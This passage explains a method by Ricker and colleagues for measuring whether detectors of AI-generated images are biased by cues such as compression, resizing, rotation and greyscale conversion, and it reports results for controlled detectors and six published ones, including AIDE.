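They average the shift separately over real and generated images and add the two averages. If compression merely hides the evidence, real images look more generated and generated images look more real, so the averages tend to cancel. If the detector treats compression as a sign of a real photograph, both averages are negative.

To check the procedure, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on the same pictures but varied which ones were compressed. The detector trained with random compression of both real and generated images had an overall shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2. The shift was 1.06 when only the real training images were compressed and 0.88 when only the generated ones were. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all test images equally and measures accuracy, gave similar results for the last two detectors even though their errors went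 in opposite directions.

They then tested six published detectors with compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and found that none was completely unbiased. On one pair of datasets, compression raised the average accuracy of a detector called AIDE, although it also made AIDE more likely to call any image real. Such a shift can raise accuracy when a detector wrongly classifies many uncompressed photographs as generated. The procedure works only for cues that an experimenter thinks to test and can add or remove without changing anything else, so it cannot test for differences in content.
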